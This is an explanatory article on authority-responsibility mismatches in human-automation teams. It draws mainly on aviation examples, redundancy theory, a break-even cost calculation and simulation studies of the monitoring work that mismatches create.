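# Authority-responsibility mismatches in human-automation teams: when they help and when they harm

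## What authority, responsibility and a mismatch are

In an authority-responsibility mismatch, one agent carries out a piece of work and a different agent has to answer for the result. On an airliner, for example, the pilots program a route into the flight management system, and from shortly after take-off the automation can control the aircraft through most phases of the flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, estimates that crews use automation for 90 percent of the time in flight, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the FAA's parent department, the DOT. Even so, *Flightpath Management* (2022), an FAA guide for airlines, asks operators to stress that the pilots remain responsible for the flight path at all times.

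Because the automation flies the aircraft while the pilots are responsible for the flight, the pilots monitor it. They compare what the aircraft is doing with what it should be doing, and they stand ready to correct it. Similarly, an air traffic controller may be responsible for the distance between two aircraft while one of the crews maintains it, and a driver may supervise a car that steers itself. In each case, someone has to judge whether the extra check is worth the work it takes.

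### Agents, functions and who answers for them

An agent is a person, a machine or a group of either that a designer can assign work to. A function is a piece of work that the team must do, such as controlling an aircraft's speed. Bhattacharyya's thesis on the design of air traffic operations, *Analysis and Synthesis of Allocations of Authority and Responsibility* (2016), uses a smaller unit, the action, which a single agent executes at a given time. Function allocation is the design decision about which agent performs each function and who answers for it.

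Bhattacharyya wants a design to specify capability, authority and responsibility for every action. Capability is an agent's ability to perform the action. It comes in degrees and can vary with circumstances. For example, an agent that lacks the right information may be unable to do something it does well at other times. Authority belongs to the agent that the design assigns to perform the action. Responsibility is a designation, usually a matter of law or policy, that makes an agent accountable for the action's outcome, whether or not that agent performed the action. A mismatch exists when the agent with responsibility for an outcome is not the agent with authority to execute the action.

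A small example from the thesis has two agents and three actions. Agent 1 can perform actions 1 and 2, and agent 2 can perform actions 2 and 3. The designer can therefore choose who performs only action 2, and assigns it to agent 1 but makes agent 2 responsible for it.

| Action | Who can do it | Who does it (authority) | Who answers for it (responsibility) | Mismatch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 | Agent 1 | Agent 1 | No |
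| 2 | Agents 1 and 2 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Yes |
| 3 | Agent 2 | Agent 2 | Agent 2 | No |

If *a(i)* is the agent with authority for action *i*, and *r(i)* is the agent with responsibility for it, the number of mismatches *M* is the number of actions for which *a(i)* ≠ *r(i)*. Here *M* = 1, because agent 1 has authority for action 2 but agent 2 bears its legal consequences. Agent 2 must therefore monitor agent 1.

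The designer could reduce *M* to zero in two ways. Agent 2 could perform action 2 itself, so that it does the work instead of monitoring it. Or agent 1 could be responsible for action 2 as well as perform it. Agent 2 would then no longer need to monitor the action, but no other party would have a formal reason to check agent 1's work.

The number of mismatches also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of an agent. In *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015) divide the work between the aircraft (the pilots and their flight management system) and the ground (the controller and the controller's software). This boundary suits a study of who should space the traffic. But the autopilot case no longer counts as a mismatch, because the crew and the automation are now one agent that both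 flies the aircraft and is responsible for the flight. An analyst looking for mismatches between people and machines has to list them as separate agents.

### Taskwork, teamwork and five requirements

Some work has to happen whoever does it. An arriving aircraft must slow down and descend under any division of labour, and researchers call this taskwork. Teamwork is the work of coordinating the agents, and its amount depends on how the designer has divided the taskwork among them. Ijtsma and colleagues place the monitoring that a mismatch creates under teamwork, together with the information transfer that it needs. (Information transfer occurs when one agent needs information that another agent's action has set, for instance a speed that the controller has assigned and the crew must fly.)

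Designers can easily overlook this kind of teamwork. A chart of who does what shows all the taskwork but none of the monitoring, unless it also lists who is responsible for each task. Monitoring can add considerable work. Bhattacharyya points out that nobody knows in advance when the other agent will fail, so the responsible agent has to keep watching, at least at some level, the whole time. It also needs the same information as the agent it is watching, or something equivalent.

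Researchers in human factors, the discipline that studies how people work with technical systems, have set out five requirements that any function allocation should meet:

1. Each agent must be capable of every function that it receives, taken singly. Designers often automate whatever they can and leave the remainder to people. The remainder tends to include watching the automation, which people do badly.
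2. Each agent must be capable of its whole set of functions together. A comfortable average can hide a spike. When a controller reroutes a flight, the crew may have to reprogram the automation, talk to the controller and find new charts all at once.
3. The allocation must work with a reasonable amount of teamwork. If agents constantly wait for one another or interrupt one another, the designer has cut the work in the wrong places.
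4. The allocation must suit the dynamics of the work. A pilot may fly by hand while an automatic throttle holds the speed, but thrust also affects pitch, so each correction by the throttle disturbs what the pilot is doing with the control column.
5. The allocation should result from deliberate decisions, and early ones, before anybody has built equipment that would be expensive to change.

A mismatch affects all five. The responsible agent must be able to monitor as well as perform its own functions, and monitoring adds to its total load. It may have to intervene when it is busiest. A designer who considers only authority will create mismatches without deciding to. Designers also commonly accept a machine for a function if it can execute the function in expected conditions, but they would ask whether a human colleague could take responsibility for it as well.

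### The several meanings of "authority"

In everyday speech, authority is the right to decide and to be obeyed, and lawyers use the word in much the same way. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and is the "final authority" on it. The rules for US domestic airlines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) go further and give the captain full authority over the other crew members and their duties, including duties that the captain holds no certificate to perform. That last provision is clear as a rule about command, but it would make no sense if authority were used in Bhattacharyya's sense, because a designer should never assign an agent an action that it cannot do.

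Whether an autopilot creates a mismatch depends on how authority is defined. If authority means being assigned to execute a task, an autopilot holding the altitude has authority while the captain has responsibility, so there is a mismatch. If authority means the right to decide, the captain has both, and there is no mismatch. The FAA avoids the issue by treating automation as a tool. Under its guidance, the "pilot flying", the crew member in charge of the flight path at that moment, counts as controlling the airplane whether the autopilot is on or off.

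The discrepancy can also run the other way. Suppose a procedure requires an operator to carry out whatever a computer recommends, and the employer holds the operator accountable for the result. There is no mismatch if we count by who executes the action, since the operator is also the one held accountable. But there is one if we count by who has the right to decide, because the computer has in effect made the decision. Ijtsma and colleagues trace the idea of a mismatch to a similar situation, in a 1985 article about computers that give expert advice.

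*Using Task Descriptions with Explicit Representation of Allocation of Functions* (Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues, 2019) separates who performs a task, who is allowed to perform it or decide about it, and who is accountable for the result. The paper applies this scheme to a ten-level automation scale common in industry. At level 6, the computer acts by itself unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time. In its analysis, the paper treats the computer as performing the function and having most of the authority, though the human can take that authority by vetoing. It assigns responsibility to the computer if the human doesn't veto, and to the human otherwise.

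The last step is hard to accept if responsibility means accountability. A computer cannot lose a licence or pay damages, so some person or organisation will have to answer for an action that nobody vetoed, and it may well be the human who had the chance to stop it. Bouzekri and colleagues do allow elsewhere that the designer of an automated system may be responsible. The same problem affects their treatment of partial driving automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. They find no mismatch because they assign responsibility for steering and speed to the system once the driver has switched it on. But if the driver remains accountable for both, there are two mismatches, one for steering and one for speed.

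The simulation studies all use authority in the execution sense, meaning the assignment to carry out a function, and the unqualified term has that meaning here. An analyst can identify this authority from a description of the operation, without first settling who would prevail in a disagreement. The definitions are not specific to aviation. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, relate control, ability, authority, responsibility and accountability to one another for people working with AI-based systems. The list of actions may be harder to carry over, because aviation has unusually explicit procedures, and a team that includes AI agents which choose their own steps may have no such list to count from.

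### Power to intervene

Power to intervene is the practical ability to stop, correct or take over a function while that can still make a difference. Someone can lack this power even if they are responsible for the function and have every right to overrule whoever is doing it. In the example with two agents, agent 2 can perform action 2 itself, so it could at least in principle redo what agent 1 gets wrong. If the designer had made agent 2 responsible for action 1 instead, *M* would also rise by one, but agent 2 would be watching an action it cannot perform. Even an agent that can perform the action has to notice the problem and have the means and time to act on it.

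Pilots can be responsible for correcting an autopilot failure that they haven't noticed. In *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, a certification policy first proposed in 1999, the FAA expects pilots to be aware when the autopilot is not performing safely and to correct it in good time. But it also notes that some autopilot failures roll the aircraft so slowly that the crew may feel nothing. In 1991, the pilots of a cruising airliner saw warning lights for the navigation system, checked their instruments and found the aircraft in a steep bank. It lost nearly 10,000 feet before they could complete the recovery, but it landed safely and nobody was hurt.

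Ice can have a similar effect. Engineers also use "authority" to mean how much effect the controls have on the aircraft's motion, and ice gradually reduces this control authority as it builds up on the airframe. The autopilot compensates, which hides the change from the crew. When it can no longer compensate, it disengages, and the pilots suddenly have to fly an aircraft that is out of trim and close to a stall. They were responsible throughout, but their power to intervene had been shrinking without their knowing it.

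The FAA's remedy was to ask manufacturers for earlier alerts. One commenter objected that alerts would change the crew's role and make pilots less likely to watch the autopilot constantly. The FAA replied that it did not intend to change anyone's role or responsibilities, and that the alerts were an added safeguard for an already vigilant crew. Whether alerts make people less vigilant is an empirical question. On paper, though, the policy did not change authority, responsibility or the number of mismatches between them. It was meant to give pilots more time to act.

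### Allocations that change

An allocation can stay fixed for a whole operation or change partway through. A crew's authority and responsibility both change when it accepts a clearance for a visual approach, or when the aircraft's traffic collision avoidance system orders a manoeuvre. Bhattacharyya expects future air traffic designs to contain many more of these changes. A count of mismatches therefore describes an operation at a given moment, and a single figure for an entire flight may miss many changes.

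The icing case is evidence against using the number of mismatches to measure danger. While the autopilot flies, it has authority over the flight path but the pilots are responsible for it, which counts as one mismatch. When the autopilot disengages, the pilots have authority as well, so the mismatch disappears just as the aircraft comes close to stalling.

The number of mismatches alone does not show whether an operation is safer or riskier. Bhattacharyya notes that designers may create a mismatch on purpose, because an agent that must answer for someone else's work provides oversight and a check on errors. But Ijtsma and colleagues include the extra monitoring among the demands that designers should detect early, before those demands overload a pilot or a controller. An operation with twenty mismatches might therefore have twenty chances to catch a mistake, or twenty duties that nobody has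 time to perform.

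## The arguments for and against separating authority from responsibility

People who take a problem to a human specialist usually hand over both the authority to solve it and responsibility for the outcome. Woods pointed out in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985) that computers that give expert advice break this pattern, because the machine works out the solution while the person who receives it remains responsible for the outcome. Ijtsma and colleagues trace the idea of a mismatch to this article.

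### Woods's double-bind

Woods analyses a hypothetical "computer consultant". Its designers concentrate on building a machine whose solutions are usually correct. The user starts a session, the machine determines which facts it needs, and the user collects them. The machine then offers a solution, perhaps with a justification, and the user acts on it or overrides it. This leaves the user to gather data for the machine and filter out its bad answers.

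Woods doubts that the user's right to overrule the machine means much in practice, because the user can only accept or reject its output. He warns that users may drift to one of two extremes. Some may always reject the output, perhaps by finding or inventing grounds to think it unreliable. Others may stop making decisions and always follow the machine, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. Woods calls this a "responsibility/authority double-bind". He uses "authority" to mean the right to decide. The user formally has that right but may lack the power to intervene.

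Woods's account of filtering helps explain why users might accept or reject every recommendation. He treats filtering as a signal detection problem. Sensitivity is how well the user can tell a correct solution from an incorrect one. The response criterion is how much evidence the user wants before accepting or rejecting a solution, given how bad each kind of mistake would be. If sensitivity is zero, the user can do no better than treat every recommendation alike. For example, if one recommendation in a hundred is wrong and the user has no idea which, a conscientious user could reject them all, which throws away 99 good answers, or accept them all, which lets the bad one through.

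Woods had reasons to expect users to have low sensitivity to the machine's bad solutions. Recognising a bad solution takes expertise, which people maintain by solving problems, and the machine now does that work. Users could check its answers by solving each problem themselves, but that would duplicate the work. Woods quotes a description of circuit-design software that lays out the wiring but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer has to finish the job without knowing why the program put everything else where it did, and so must rethink the whole problem from the beginning.

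Woods is arguing about a hypothetical system and gives no figures for how often users fall into either extreme. He does cite earlier studies that observed the double-bind with simpler decision aids and in an automated steel mill. He also cites mathematical models of a machine and a person who make decisions in series. In those models, the pair can do better or worse than the machine alone, depending on how readily the machine raises an alarm, how busy the person is and how the person monitors. So separating the two roles risks creating the double-bind but doesn't make it inevitable.

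Woods's preferred remedy is for the person to solve the problem and the machine to act more like a member of staff, pointing out side effects, missing prerequisites or flaws in the plan. The person then has both authority and responsibility, and the machine still checks the work. This matters for the case in favour of mismatches, because a team can have crosschecking without a mismatch.

### Mismatches as deliberate redundancy

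A deliberate mismatch is a form of redundancy because the agent responsible for the work has a reason to notice and correct the other agent's errors. Bhattacharyya weighs this benefit against the burden of monitoring continuously with equivalent information, a task poorly suited to people. Deciding whether to intervene may also be difficult and urgent, and the responsible agent may have to redo the work.

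Suppose an air traffic controller is responsible for the distance between two aircraft while the crew of the second aircraft maintains it. To check the crew, the controller needs to know both aircraft's positions and speeds and the gap the crew is trying to hold. If the gap starts to close, the controller has to judge whether the crew has noticed and is already slowing down. Waiting uses up time the controller may need, but an unnecessary instruction could disturb a correction that was already working.

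Bhattacharyya notes that agents communicate efficiently when they transfer as little information as possible, but that safety requires them to share more so they can catch one another's errors. A designer who removes the extra messages to save work may therefore also remove the redundancy that the mismatch was supposed to provide.

### What the redundancy argument requires

A mismatch works as redundancy only if the two agents' errors are reasonably independent. Otherwise, the checker will tend to be wrong at the same time as the agent it is checking. The checker also needs information that reveals the error, time to act on it and the power to intervene.

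All of these conditions must hold for the checker to correct an error. Suppose the checker's information reveals 90 percent of errors, the checker notices 80 percent of those in time, and it can correct 85 percent of the ones it notices. It will then correct about 61 percent of all errors (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85). Giving a person responsibility doesn't by itself raise any of these percentages, although it may make the person try harder.

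Research on human oversight of AI has produced a similar list. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is close to the power to intervene, and epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation. Self-control means being in control of one's own actions and attention, and fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. Designers have limited influence over intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work may encourage good intentions, though it will not stop someone whose interests conflict with the role. Independence is not a separate condition, but an overseer who relies on the same faulty data as the system arguably lacks epistemic access.

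In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than participants who had a choice. This fits Woods's worry that users who are responsible in name only stop treating the decision as their own. But the finding is about how people see their role, so it doesn't show how many errors they catch.

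### Independent errors and common causes

Engineers have relied on redundancy for decades because adding a backup greatly reduces the calculated chance of failure. Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009) traces the modern form of the idea to a 1956 paper by John von Neumann, who was trying to build reliable computers out of unreliable vacuum tubes. If a component and its independent backup each have a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period, the chance that both fail is 0.0001², or one in 100 million.

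The calculation holds only if the failures are independent. In 1996, the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 produced a number too large for the system to handle. The computer shut down and passed control to an identical backup, which had already shut down for the same reason. The rocket broke up within a minute of launch. A company that uses one copy of an AI model to check another should expect a similar problem, since an input that misleads one may well mislead both.

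Components can also fail together because of something outside them. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747, which the industry had considered practically impossible. People can be a common cause too. When several engines failed on a Lockheed L-1011, investigators found that the same people had serviced all three engines and left the same seals out of each.

Engineers usually reply that they can make the backup different from the original by using another design team or data source. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft over wide oceans, for example, must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. Downer reports experiments in which diverse designs were safer than identical duplicates but less safe than full independence would predict. He concludes that redundancy is still useful, but that the simple calculation overstates how much it helps.

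On this argument, a person seems well suited to checking a machine, because the two work so differently. Downer notes that people can respond creatively to failures that no designer foresaw. But if a pilot and an autopilot both rely on the same faulty altitude reading, neither will detect that the aircraft is at the wrong height. Two of the conditions therefore conflict, because the easiest way to give a monitor adequate information is to show it the other agent's data, and then both share any error in that data. Equivalent information from a separate source is better, though it usually costs more.

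An additional component can also introduce new dangers. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster, from an explosion or losing both engines, is about 2.8 percent. With four engines it is about 3.9 percent, because losing every engine is very unlikely but twice as many engines might explode. The equivalent danger in a mismatch is a monitor that intervenes wrongly. In 1989, for example, the crew of a British Midland airliner responded to trouble in one engine by shutting down the other, which was working.

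Downer also describes a motive, largely unrelated to safety, for relying on a human check. A system with redundant parts needs a device or a person to decide which part has failed. A manufacturer that uses a device has to show that the device is reliable too. The regulator assesses pilots separately from the aircraft, so giving the job to a pilot makes the calculation for the aircraft look better even if the whole operation is no safer. The pilot may also be blamed when something goes wrong. A mismatch presented as a safety measure could have the same origin, so it is worth asking whether anyone has checked that the responsible person can do the monitoring.

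### When agents rely on each other

Unlike machines, people may slack off because a backup exists. Scott Sagan's article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) gives this as one of three reasons why adding guards to nuclear facilities after the September 11 attacks could make them less secure. More guards mean more chances of hiring someone working for the attackers, which is a common-cause failure. Guards may also shirk, each assuming that somebody else will act. Finally, an organisation that feels safer may take more risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation.

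In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), Norman applies the point about shirking to NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people took part in reviews without catching the fault. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to catch it, but the case cannot show this because nobody knows what a smaller group would have found.

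Sagan's argument applies only partly to mismatches. In a group of guards, it may be unclear who should act, but in a mismatch one identified agent has to answer for the outcome, which should reduce the temptation to leave the problem to others. However, the agent doing the work may take less care because someone else will answer for it, and the responsible agent may watch less closely because the other one seems competent. If the agent doing the work is a machine, its designers may be the ones who take less care. Downer argues that confidence in redundancy can make rigorous testing seem less necessary.

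In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a direct reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) accepts that people affect one another's performance but questions how strongly. Sagan's model of shirking starts with a single guard who is 75 percent effective. Each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards achieve nothing. Bunn changes one assumption, multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting 0.15. The table shows what the two versions imply if guards succeed or fail independently and one success is enough to stop an attack.

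| Number of guards | Effectiveness of the force, subtracting 0.15 | Effectiveness of the force, multiplying by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Adding a second guard helps in both versions, but they differ on the effect of adding more. A mismatch typically adds one checker to one performer, so it could be worthwhile even under Sagan's pessimistic assumption, provided that their errors are independent. That assumption gives less support to adding a third or fourth layer of responsibility.

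Bunn also describes how extra people can help. A larger force can require two people to be present wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe. Guards who might flee if they expected to be outgunned may fight if there are enough of them to win. He stresses that there are no public data on how strong any of these effects are, and recommends measuring them in exercises with mock attackers.

Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Insider threats made adding guards backfire, and shirking made that effect worse. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to insiders. These results depend on the model's assumption that the organisation's capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows, which makes infiltration easier with every round of hiring. An organisation that also expanded supervision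 might do better. The paper also reports an objection by Apostolakis, who doubted that adding guards counts as redundancy, since one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. The same objection applies to a mismatch in which the responsible agent could not perform the function it is monitoring.

Whether shirking cancels the benefit of an additional checker may depend on how much effort the checking takes. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short formal model, finds that adding redundancy can make a team less reliable because its members rely on one another. But the team need not become less reliable if members can avoid much of the burden of monitoring by reducing their effort only slightly.

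### A break-even example

A calculation with hypothetical numbers can express the arguments on both sides. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1 percent of its actions (*p* = 0.01) and each uncorrected error causes a loss of 1,000 units (*L* = 1,000). Without a check, the expected loss is 10 units per action. Suppose a second agent then becomes responsible for the outcome, monitors the work and catches a fraction *c* of the errors in time to prevent the loss.

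The check has costs too. Monitoring takes 2 units of effort per action, and wrong interventions cost another 0.5 on average. The two agents also need a connection, and the possibility that an attacker will compromise it costs 1 unit in expectation. The total cost, *K*, is 3.5 units per action, so the net gain from checking is:

*p* × *L* × *c* − *K*

If the second agent catches 60 percent of errors, checking saves 6 units and uses 3.5, for a net gain of 2.5. If it catches 30 percent, checking saves 3 units, for a net loss of 0.5. Checking breaks even at a catch rate of 35 percent.

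| Situation | Error rate | Catch rate | Loss avoided | Cost of checking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective check | 0.01 | 0.6 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Break-even | 0.01 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Weak check | 0.01 | 0.3 | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Effective check, more reliable performer | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.5 | −2.9 |

A shared source of error is enough to make an effective check weak. If half of the errors come from bad data that both agents trust, and the monitor catches none of those but 60 percent of the rest, it catches 30 percent overall. Too little time or power to intervene would also lower the rate. Real catch rates vary with the task and have to be measured in experiments.

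Reliance on the monitor affects the error rate instead. Suppose the monitor still catches 60 percent of errors, but the agent doing the work becomes less careful because someone is watching. Once the agent's error rate rises above about 1.6 percent, the remaining losses plus the cost of checking exceed the original 10 units.

In the last row of the table, the automation has improved to make a tenth as many errors, and nothing else has changed. Even a perfect monitor could then save only 1 unit per action, at a cost of 3.5. That would favour removing the check, unless the remaining errors cost much more, as they often do in aviation. If an error cost 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the expected loss would be back to 10, and a 60 percent catch rate would again produce a gain of 2.5. But people are poor at watching for very rare failures, so the catch rate might not stay at 60 percent.

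The example treats each action separately, but one person may have to monitor several. Suppose an operation has two mismatches of this kind. If two people each monitor one action and catch 60 percent of the errors, the operation gains 5 units in total. If one person monitors both, and divided attention lowers the catch rate to 30 percent, the operation loses 1 unit, even though it has the same number of mismatches.

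## Counting mismatches and simulating the work they create

The break-even example used an invented figure for the work of monitoring. Engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology have tried to predict how much monitoring a proposed operation would need. They simulate the operation action by action, using software that records each time one agent has to check another. They studied a pilot working with one aircraft's automation, and then several aircraft working with an air traffic controller.

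### Counts for a pilot and the automation

Kim (2011), in *Model-based metrics of human-automation function allocation in complex work environments*, developed numerical measures of how a designer has divided work between people and machines. Pritchett, Kim and Feigh later published the modelling method in *Modeling human-automation function allocation* (2014) and the measures in *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014). There are eight of these metrics:

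- workload
- stability of the person's work environment
- mismatches between responsibility and authority
- incoherence, meaning that the designer has split up work that belongs together
- interruptions by the automation
- use of the automation outside the conditions it can handle
- limits on how far people can adapt to circumstances
- mission performance

Pritchett, Kim and Feigh warn that improving one metric may worsen another, so designers should look at all eight together.

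Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a final report to NASA on work done between 2006 and 2010, gives the fullest account of the mismatch metric. Johnson measures mismatches in two ways. The static measure is the number of mismatched functions, which an analyst can count from a list without running a simulation. The dynamic measure is the number of monitoring actions that those mismatches cause during a simulated flight, along with the time those actions take.

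The simulated pilot flies an arrival and approach under one of four allocations. In the most automated one, the automation receives the controller's instructions directly, an arrangement Johnson treats as notional. In the least automated one, the pilot keeps setting new targets for heading, speed and vertical speed, and the automation holds them. Johnson simulated 90 flights for each allocation, including late descents, changes of route and unexpected tailwinds.

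| Allocation | What the automation does | Mismatches | Coherence | Interruptions per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | Receives instructions, follows the route and the vertical profile, holds heading, speed and vertical speed | 3 | 67% | 0.18 |
| Mostly automated | The same, except that the pilot receives the instructions | 2 | 71% | 0.22 |
| Mixed | Follows the route, and holds the speed and vertical speed that the pilot sets | 1 | 67% | 0.99 |
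| Mostly manual | Holds the heading, speed and vertical speed that the pilot sets | 0 | 76% | 1.03 |

The three mismatches in the highly automated allocation concern the vertical profile, the waypoints and communication with the controller. They require the pilot to do tasks such as confirming the target altitude and following the aircraft's progress towards the next waypoint. Each time the pilot takes back one of these functions, one mismatch disappears.

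The zero in the last row is correct only if the automation is responsible for heading, airspeed and vertical speed, which it still controls in the mostly manual allocation. Johnson reasons that an autoflight system certified for these basic tasks may have responsibility for them as well as authority. But if the pilot remains accountable for the whole flight, as the aviation rules suggest, then all three functions are mismatched in every allocation. The counts become 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the ranking stays the same.

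The pilot may still have to monitor when the mismatch count is zero. In Johnson's mostly manual allocation, the pilot still watches heading trends and the airspeed in the descent. The report classes this as "other" monitoring because the automation is supposedly responsible for those functions. The choice of who is responsible can therefore change how monitoring is classed without changing what the pilot does.

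### What happens to monitoring when the pilot is busy

Johnson's simulated pilots don't always do the monitoring that a mismatch requires. They can work in three ways. A "strategic" pilot plans ahead, a "tactical" one adjusts things at regular intervals, and an "opportunistic" one reacts to whatever stands out. Strategic and tactical pilots did the required monitoring, but opportunistic pilots dropped it. Pilots also dropped it when they reached a limit on how many actions they could handle at once.

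These results depend on how Johnson modelled the pilot. The model assumes that monitoring has a lower priority than other work, so an overloaded pilot is bound to drop it. The simulation doesn't show whether real pilots do this. If they do, an allocation with three mismatches would require the most monitoring, but a busy pilot might do almost none of it.

This makes the dynamic measure hard to interpret. If a simulation records few monitoring actions, the allocation may have few mismatches, or it may have many and the pilot is too busy to do the monitoring they require. An analyst needs to know both how many checks the allocation requires and how many the pilot performs, because the difference is the number of checks missed.

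Johnson considers the metric to have captured the problem because the number of mismatches and the predicted monitoring both rise as the automation takes on more functions. This is weak validation because the modeller decides which functions are mismatched and which monitoring actions go with them, so monitoring will rise with mismatches almost by construction. A stronger test would compare the predicted monitoring with pilots' actual monitoring, or the number of mismatches with the number of errors that crews miss. Johnson does recommend strengthening the validation in future work.

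The other metrics also show why a designer shouldn't simply choose the allocation with the fewest mismatches. The mostly manual allocation had none by Johnson's count, but its pilots had more than five times as many interruptions as those in the highly automated one. Johnson attributes most of the difference to speed control. When the aircraft flew faster than planned, the automation displayed a message asking for more drag, sometimes in the middle of a checklist. Mission performance was better with pilots managing the flight path directly when they had to descend rapidly, but better with the automation in a tailwind that required constant small corrections.

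Automation also saved the pilot little work. Pilots performed slightly fewer actions in the highly automated allocation than in the mostly manual one, but they spent about as long on them in total, because monitoring had replaced much of the manual work.

### How the simulation creates monitoring actions

The simulations of Johnson's pilots and the later air-ground teams both use Work Models that Compute (WMC), an open-source program. WMC's description of the work is separate from its description of the agents, so an analyst can give an action, such as lowering the landing gear, to a different agent without rewriting the model.

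In WMC, actions affect one another through resources, which are items of information about the state of the world. An action "gets" the resources it needs and "sets" others. For example, the action that commands a speed for the descent gets the altitude and the distance to the runway, then sets the commanded airspeed. Each action also determines when it should next occur. Some happen once per aircraft, while others recur throughout the approach.

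For the air-ground studies, Bhattacharyya extended the program so that it adds monitoring by itself. The simulation repeats the following steps until the scenario ends:

1. WMC keeps a list of actions in the order in which they are due. It takes the first one and moves the clock to that time.
2. It passes the action to the agent with authority, which executes it.
3. It looks up which agent is responsible for the action. If that is a different agent, WMC creates a monitoring action and schedules it immediately afterwards.
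4. It gives the responsible agent both authority and responsibility for the monitoring action.
5. The original action sets the time of its next occurrence, and WMC puts it back in the list.

The fourth step keeps WMC from adding monitoring actions indefinitely. If a third agent were responsible for the monitoring, WMC would have to create another action to monitor the monitor, and perhaps another after that.

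Suppose the controller decides what speed an aircraft should fly, the crew enters that speed into the autoflight system, and the controller is responsible for both actions. When the entry is due, WMC simulates the crew making it. Because the controller is responsible for the entry, WMC then adds one monitoring action to the controller's work. It also logs a transfer of information from the controller to the crew, because the crew needed the speed the controller had chosen.

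Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2016), in *Modeling the monitoring inherent within aviation function allocations*, present this automatic detection as a way to compare many allocations without having to work out in advance every check each one might require. It also lets designers look for excessive monitoring before running experiments with real pilots and controllers.

### Three aircraft on approach to Schiphol

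In Bhattacharyya's case study, three aircraft land on the same runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Aircraft 1 arrives from the west and aircraft 2 and 3 from the east, and their routes merge shortly before the final approach. Normally, aircraft 1 slots in between the other two. Each following aircraft adjusts its speed to keep a set interval behind the one ahead, and the leading aircraft can keep to an efficient planned descent.

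In the off-nominal scenario, aircraft 1 has priority to land. Aircraft 2 and 3 must turn away from the planned route and rejoin it later so that aircraft 1 can pass in front of them.

The study groups the work into eight blocks and divides them between "air" (the three crews with their onboard automation) and "ground" (the controller and the controller's tools). There are five ways to divide authority:

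1. The ground performs everything.
2. The crews control the vertical profile, the heading, and the flaps and landing gear.
3. The crews also enter the speeds.
4. The crews also manage the route.
5. The crews perform everything, which adds deciding when to descend, deciding what speed to fly and dealing with off-nominal situations.

The same five divisions also serve as allocations of responsibility. Each division after the first gives the crews all the blocks from the previous one and at least one more, so the number of mismatched blocks is the difference between the number the crews perform and the number they are responsible for.

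| | Crews answer for 0 blocks | Crews answer for 3 | Crews answer for 4 | Crews answer for 5 | Crews answer for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Crews perform 0 blocks** | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| **Crews perform 3** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| **Crews perform 4** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **Crews perform 5** | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Crews perform 8** | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Bhattacharyya simulated all 25 combinations in both scenarios, for a total of 50 runs. Two more runs, one per scenario, tested a deliberately incoherent allocation in which air and ground take turns performing closely related actions and each is responsible for everything the other does.

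### How much work the monitoring adds

The taskwork comes to the same number of actions in every allocation. Mismatches are what increase the total.

The number of monitoring actions, *W*, is the sum of *n(i)* over all actions for which *a(i)* ≠ *r(i)*, where *n(i)* is the number of times action *i* occurs, and *a(i)* and *r(i)* are again the agents with authority and responsibility for it. The program creates exactly one monitoring action each time a mismatched action occurs, so *W* is largest when every action is mismatched. This happens when the crews perform everything and the controller is responsible for everything, or the reverse. *W* then equals the number of primary actions, and monitoring doubles the team's taskload.

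Ijtsma and colleagues, who ran the same 25 combinations, conclude that responsibility affects an agent's total taskload more than authority does. This is surprising given how the simulation works. An agent performs every action for which it has authority and monitors every other action for which it has responsibility. Its total taskload is therefore the number of actions for which it has authority, responsibility, or both, so swapping the two allocations does not change the total.

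For example, suppose the crews perform three blocks and are responsible for five, or the reverse, where they perform five and are responsible for three. Both cases have the same two mismatched blocks, entering speeds and managing the route, and in both the crews and the controller each deal with five blocks. In the first case the crews monitor the controller's work on the mismatched blocks, and in the second the controller monitors the crews' work. The study shows that responsibility can create as much work as authority, so a designer who considers only authority may miss up to half of the total.

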